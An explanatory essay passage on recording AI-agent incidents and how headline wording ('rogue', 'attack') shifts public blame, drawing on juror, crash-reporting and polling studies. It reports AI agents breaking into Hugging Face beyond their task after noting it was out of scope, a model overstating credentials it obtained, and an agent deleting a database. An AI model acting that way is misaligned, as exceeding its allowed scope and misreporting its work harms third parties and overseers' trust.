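A trace with no mention of harm does not prove that the agent was unaware of it, either. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model. An agent's own account can also be unreliable evidence of severity. During the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as secret. An investigator who copied its progress reports into the record would have overstated the damage.

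When a near miss scores zero for actual severity, classifiers usually leave potential severity blank or enter zero there too. Doing that for AISI's test would rate an attempt to compromise a public software project the same as 20 unread forms. The opposite mistake is to assume the worst conceivable outcome for every incident. Classifiers can keep the estimate tied to the event by naming the safeguard that worked and what would probably have happened without it.

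If a record's summary uses the word "attack" and its other fields list an unknown hostile party, purpose and high severity, with no separate evidence for any of them, somebody has inferred those fields from the label. The assessment that Anthropic published in September is a better example. It rated each of three agents on several behaviours separately, using colours from red to green, which showed differences that a single grade would have hidden. Opus 4.7 got green for accepting that its target was a real company, but yellow for showing too little concern about the effects and for not checking whether it had permission.

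The last error is never revising the record. A record has this problem if its revision date is older than the best published evidence. Waiting for certainty before creating a record avoids the error but can delay other people's response to the incident. Fischer and Presta report that when OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Australian breach, it admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. An early record with "possible" in several fields would have let the Australian government start checking its own systems. AISI's record will need another revision when METR reports, even if the only change is from "probable" to "established".

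## How the wording of a report affects blame and public opinion

An incident record can hold a dozen separate judgements, but most people learn about an incident from a headline, which has room for one or two. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, the German broadcaster DW ran a story by Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. NPR ran *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* a day later. In its announcement, OpenAI had called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test, but it had not used the word "rogue".

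### The dispute over "rogue"

Calling an AI "rogue" suggests that it turned against its maker, and several critics objected that this excuses the maker. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said the real story was OpenAI's neglect of "very basic engineering practices". In her view, talk of autonomy lets the company escape responsibility and makes its models look unstoppable. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that switching off safeguards was "a human decision" and that the system had followed its instructions.

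In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, a Lawfare essay, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI described its own control failure as a feat by its models, so that the apology "doubles as an advertisement". The remedy also looked to her like a sales pitch, because OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives defenders access to its cyber models. She does not claim that OpenAI staged the breach. She worries that lawmakers who see an overpowerful machine will choose a kill switch over the liability rules, audits of test environments and compulsory reporting that she thinks the incident calls for.

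The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, answers a different critic, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, who had warned against the word "rogue" because the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Häggström accepts that they kept the goal OpenAI had given them, but he finds "didn't go rogue" deeply misleading because it sounds reassuring. He compares the case to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips causes a catastrophe without ever changing its goal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise says that the AI pursued success at its task in ways its makers had not intended.

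This disagreement is partly about what "rogue" means. Buckley uses it for an AI with an agenda of its own, and Häggström uses it for one that does dangerous things its makers did not want. The agents went rogue only in Häggström's sense.

Klonick says OpenAI's July account described neither negligence nor a misconfigured test environment. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI said it had run the test without its usual filters and needed better monitoring of internal tests. But she is right about the emphasis. In the passage on the intrusion, the models are the subject of almost every verb, and they identify, exploit, infer and gain access. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". It credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion but gave no dates, so readers could not tell that OpenAI's own alert came six days after Hugging Face cut the agents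 off. It also did not mention the alert its staff had investigated in June.

In August OpenAI was franker about the models and itself. It called the agents' actions "misaligned" and admitted that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings had contributed to the incident. The critics' best evidence is OpenAI's own measurement of how much its choices mattered. Using ChatGPT's standard system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test by a factor of more than 100.

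The claim that the agents only followed instructions is less well supported. Cools and the computer scientist Cal Newport both made it in July, with Newport writing that hacking into servers was exactly what such systems are designed to do. A month later, the reasoning traces showed that agents had noted Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical". If the instructions and missing safeguards alone had determined how the agents behaved, those agents would have joined in too.

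Eryk Salvaggio wrote *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published by Cybernetic Forests, after the August reports, and he still rejects the word "rogue", preferring "off leash". He points to the missing safeguards, the unsolved tasks and the agents' route to the internet. He also quotes an agent that noted the intrusion was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Salvaggio uses this quote to show where the trouble started, but it is equally good evidence that the agent had registered a limit and crossed it.

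His metaphor shows how the two sides can be compatible. Someone who lets a dangerous dog off its lead is to blame for the bite, even though the dog did the biting. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton argues that AI companies are responsible for their models' behaviour and that they don't fully control those models. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also doubts that any marketing benefit could outweigh the damage of a model attacking other companies. That counters the claim that the breach was a stunt, but not Klonick's milder claim that OpenAI made the best of a bad situation.

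### Evidence from road crashes

Both sides assume that wording changes whom readers blame. Some of the clearest evidence comes from traffic reporting. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with three versions of a news report about a crash. One focused on the pedestrian, one focused on the driver, and the third placed the crash in a wider pattern by adding details of the road and figures for similar crashes. Some of the edits were as small as adding "by a car" to "A pedestrian was hit and killed", an example given in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020).

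Focusing on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30% and increased blame for the driver, according to *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet from the Pittsburgh cycling group BikePGH. The version that described the wider pattern mainly affected what readers wanted done, increasing support for pavements, crossings and lower speed limits.

"An AI agent deleted the database" tells readers more than "the database was deleted" because it identifies what issued the command. But it may still leave out the people responsible, just as "hit by a car" leaves out the driver. Readers of a crash report know that a driver controls the car, whereas people disagree about whether an AI agent is more like the car or the driver.

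### How people divide blame between an AI and its makers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this in five experiments with British and American participants. Everyone read a story in which a person and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. In one experiment, three groups of just over 50 people each read a version that gave the AI a different amount of freedom.

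| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sought power on its own initiative and chose hacking | 49 | 73 |

The middle row is closest to the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents chose the target and the means but not the goal. The last row fits Buckley's sense of "rogue". Participants blamed the AI almost equally in both, so the distinction that divides Buckley and Häggström may matter little to ordinary readers. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect because the groups were so small.

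In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Ratings of the user fell, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the version where the AI chose to hack, participants gave the developer and the AI similar scores for causing the loss. Participants did not treat the developer's fault as an excuse for the AI, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to describe both the company's failures and the model's conduct.

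Participants also judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored its security test results or had never run the tests. Lawyers might call the first recklessness and the second negligence. The two stories also differed in what the user asked for, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. Still, if a report depends on readers noticing this distinction, it should probably state it explicitly.

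When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. The two versions were tested in separate experiments whose participants differed in average age, so part of the drop may have another cause. Still, a report that lists a model, a scaffold, a proxy and a message board as separate actors could draw attention away from the people behind them.

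Carro and Lagnado let participants assign as much blame as they liked to each party, but a court has to divide a fixed total, and software cannot pay a share of the damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI and to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Of these participants, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. In a case about lost business data, 37% of responses did so.

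The researchers then told all the participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI. Three participants had first divided the fault identically in a case about a leaked manuscript, giving the AI 15%, and each reassigned that 15% differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
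| The company takes over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| The victim and user take over more than the AI's share | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Proportional rescaling removes the AI's share of fault, *a*, and changes another party's share from *s* to 100*s* ÷ (100 − *a*). If the company should take on all of the AI's fault, the victim or user wrongly received some of it in 71 of 97 responses (73%). If proportional rescaling is fair, the victim or user received too much of it in 26 of 95 (27%).

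The lower figure is safer to quote because the higher one depends on a contestable view of what companies owe. Even the lower figure may partly reflect people reconsidering their answers, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list. But the direction of the change is worrying for victims. In a case like Replit's, a reader who first blames the agent and then learns that it cannot pay might decide that Lemkin should have kept better backups.

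Neither study tested wording, however. Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of the story, and Nguyen and colleagues changed who could receive fault.

### Whether human-like descriptions matter

Many critics of the word "rogue" object to describing AI in human terms at all. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that treating an AI as an autonomous agent tempts people to blame the system instead of the humans behind it. This is plausible, but Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI in their cases and attributing a mind to everyday AI systems. Blame correlated at 0.12 with attributing the ability to plan and at 0.11 with attributing the capacity to feel, and neither correlation differed clearly from zero.

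*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of describing AI in human terms. The 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, with or without this kind of wording. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while its counterpart referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

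The researchers compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on all but one outcome, for which it was inconclusive. The outcomes included how participants ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI. For the articles on language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

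The warnings, by contrast, made readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility readers assigned to users and developers. This suggests that alarming content can change opinions of AI without changing whom people hold responsible.

Wording may still affect blame. Hou and colleagues tested whether human-like language changes general attitudes, so they asked about responsibility in new situations, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Goddard and colleagues measured blame for the crash that people had just read about. The edits also differed. Replacing "was hit" with "a driver hit" adds an actor to the sentence, while replacing "decides" with "produces" does not.

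### Polls since July

After the summer's incidents, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible when AI systems gain unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. The company that built and deployed the system was chosen by 56%, individual researchers or engineers by 14%, government by 8% and the company whose systems the AI had entered by 7%. Another 14% did not know. Most respondents (64%) wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes.

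Respondents probably had no way to blame the AI itself, because the published answers add up to 99% and do not include it. This result therefore does not prove that talk of rogue AI had fooled no one. Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame the AI, and when it had picked the crime, they blamed it more than they blamed its user.

American polls show widespread worry about AI but little sign of change. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 adults on 25–27 July and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The questions differed slightly, so the similar results may be partly coincidence.

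Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, before the disclosures. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 33% would probably be higher if the headlines had convinced the public that rogue machines were the main danger, but the spring figure is unknown.

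None of these polls can isolate the effect of a word, because none reported giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups. People who read about "rogue" agents may also have read different newspapers and already held different views. A pollster could easily test the effect by asking a randomly chosen half of the sample about "AI agents that went rogue" and the other half about "AI agents that a company was testing".

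### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people assign blame differently when an incident caused by an AI agent is called an "accident", "misbehaviour" or an "attack". In a simple experiment, researchers could write a short report about an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test, and randomly assign readers to versions that use one of these words or the neutral "incident". Half of each group would also read that the company running the test had switched off safeguards, to show whether the label still matters once readers know what people did.

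Readers would rate how much they blame the agent, developer, deployer and victim on separate scales, as in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, and then divide a fixed total of blame among them, as jurors do. They would also say whether they thought any person had wanted the harm, which remedy they preferred and how capable they thought the model was. The question about capability would test Klonick's claim about advertising. A second story, perhaps about a deleted database, would help check that the result doesn't depend on one plot.

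The study would need about 400 readers per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly five to seven points out of 100 on Carro and Lagnado's scales. A follow-up should replace the label a week later, as happened in the Hugging Face case, and measure whether readers change how much blame they assign, because if they don't, the first label matters far more than the final one.

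### One headline, six ways

Until someone runs that study, the evidence supports a few modest rules. The traffic experiment is a good reason to name whoever acted, and the mock-juror results are a reason not to name the agent alone. Since Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame a developer without excusing the AI, a writer can report both the agents' conduct and the company's decisions without worrying that readers will blame only one. Writers have little reason to remove every human-like verb, because "the agents chose a target" is clear and the alternatives are often clumsy.

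Other rules are meant to keep reports accurate and are not based on experiments. A writer should qualify "attack" when no person meant harm, use "accident" only for harm that came without clear warning, and attribute a contested word only to someone who used it.

Headlines about the intrusion show how much a few words can leave out. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) names the company and avoids "rogue". It refers to one model, though OpenAI had said that more than one was involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses entirely on the company and omits the agents. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* mentions both the company and the agents but does not indicate that nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026)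 uses the phrase "computer network exploitation", which is so neutral that a lay reader might not recognise a break-in.

The table starts with DW's headline and rewrites it in five ways. The implications are judgements, since nobody has tested these versions on readers.

| Headline | What it implies | How well it fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup | One model turned on its maker, as the maker admits | Poorly: many agents took part, and OpenAI's announcement did not use the word |
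| Startup hacked in AI incident | Nobody in particular did it | True, but omits OpenAI and its agents |
| OpenAI hacked startup | The company wanted the break-in | Poorly: no evidence shows that anyone ordered it |
| Accident during AI test exposes startup | Nobody had any warning | Poorly: agents had noted the limits of their task, and staff had seen earlier signs |
| AI agents attack startup | Hostile machines, perhaps sent by an enemy | Right about the technique, silent about the company |
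| OpenAI's agents broke into startup during test without usual safeguards | The agents did it, under conditions the company chose | Well, though it does not cover what the agents knew |

The last version is longer, but OpenAI had disclosed every fact in it by 21 July. The story's opening sentence could add that the company had found no sign that anyone ordered the break-in. After 26 August, it could also mention that some agents had written that Hugging Face was outside their task.

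Adding context takes more care, because the traffic experiment suggests that context changes which remedies readers support. Mentioning that Anthropic's and AISI's tests also led to intrusions makes the problem look common to the industry and may favour general rules, whereas the problem looks like one company's negligence if the report mentions only the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated in June. Both facts are relevant, so a full report should include both, whichever remedy the writer prefers.
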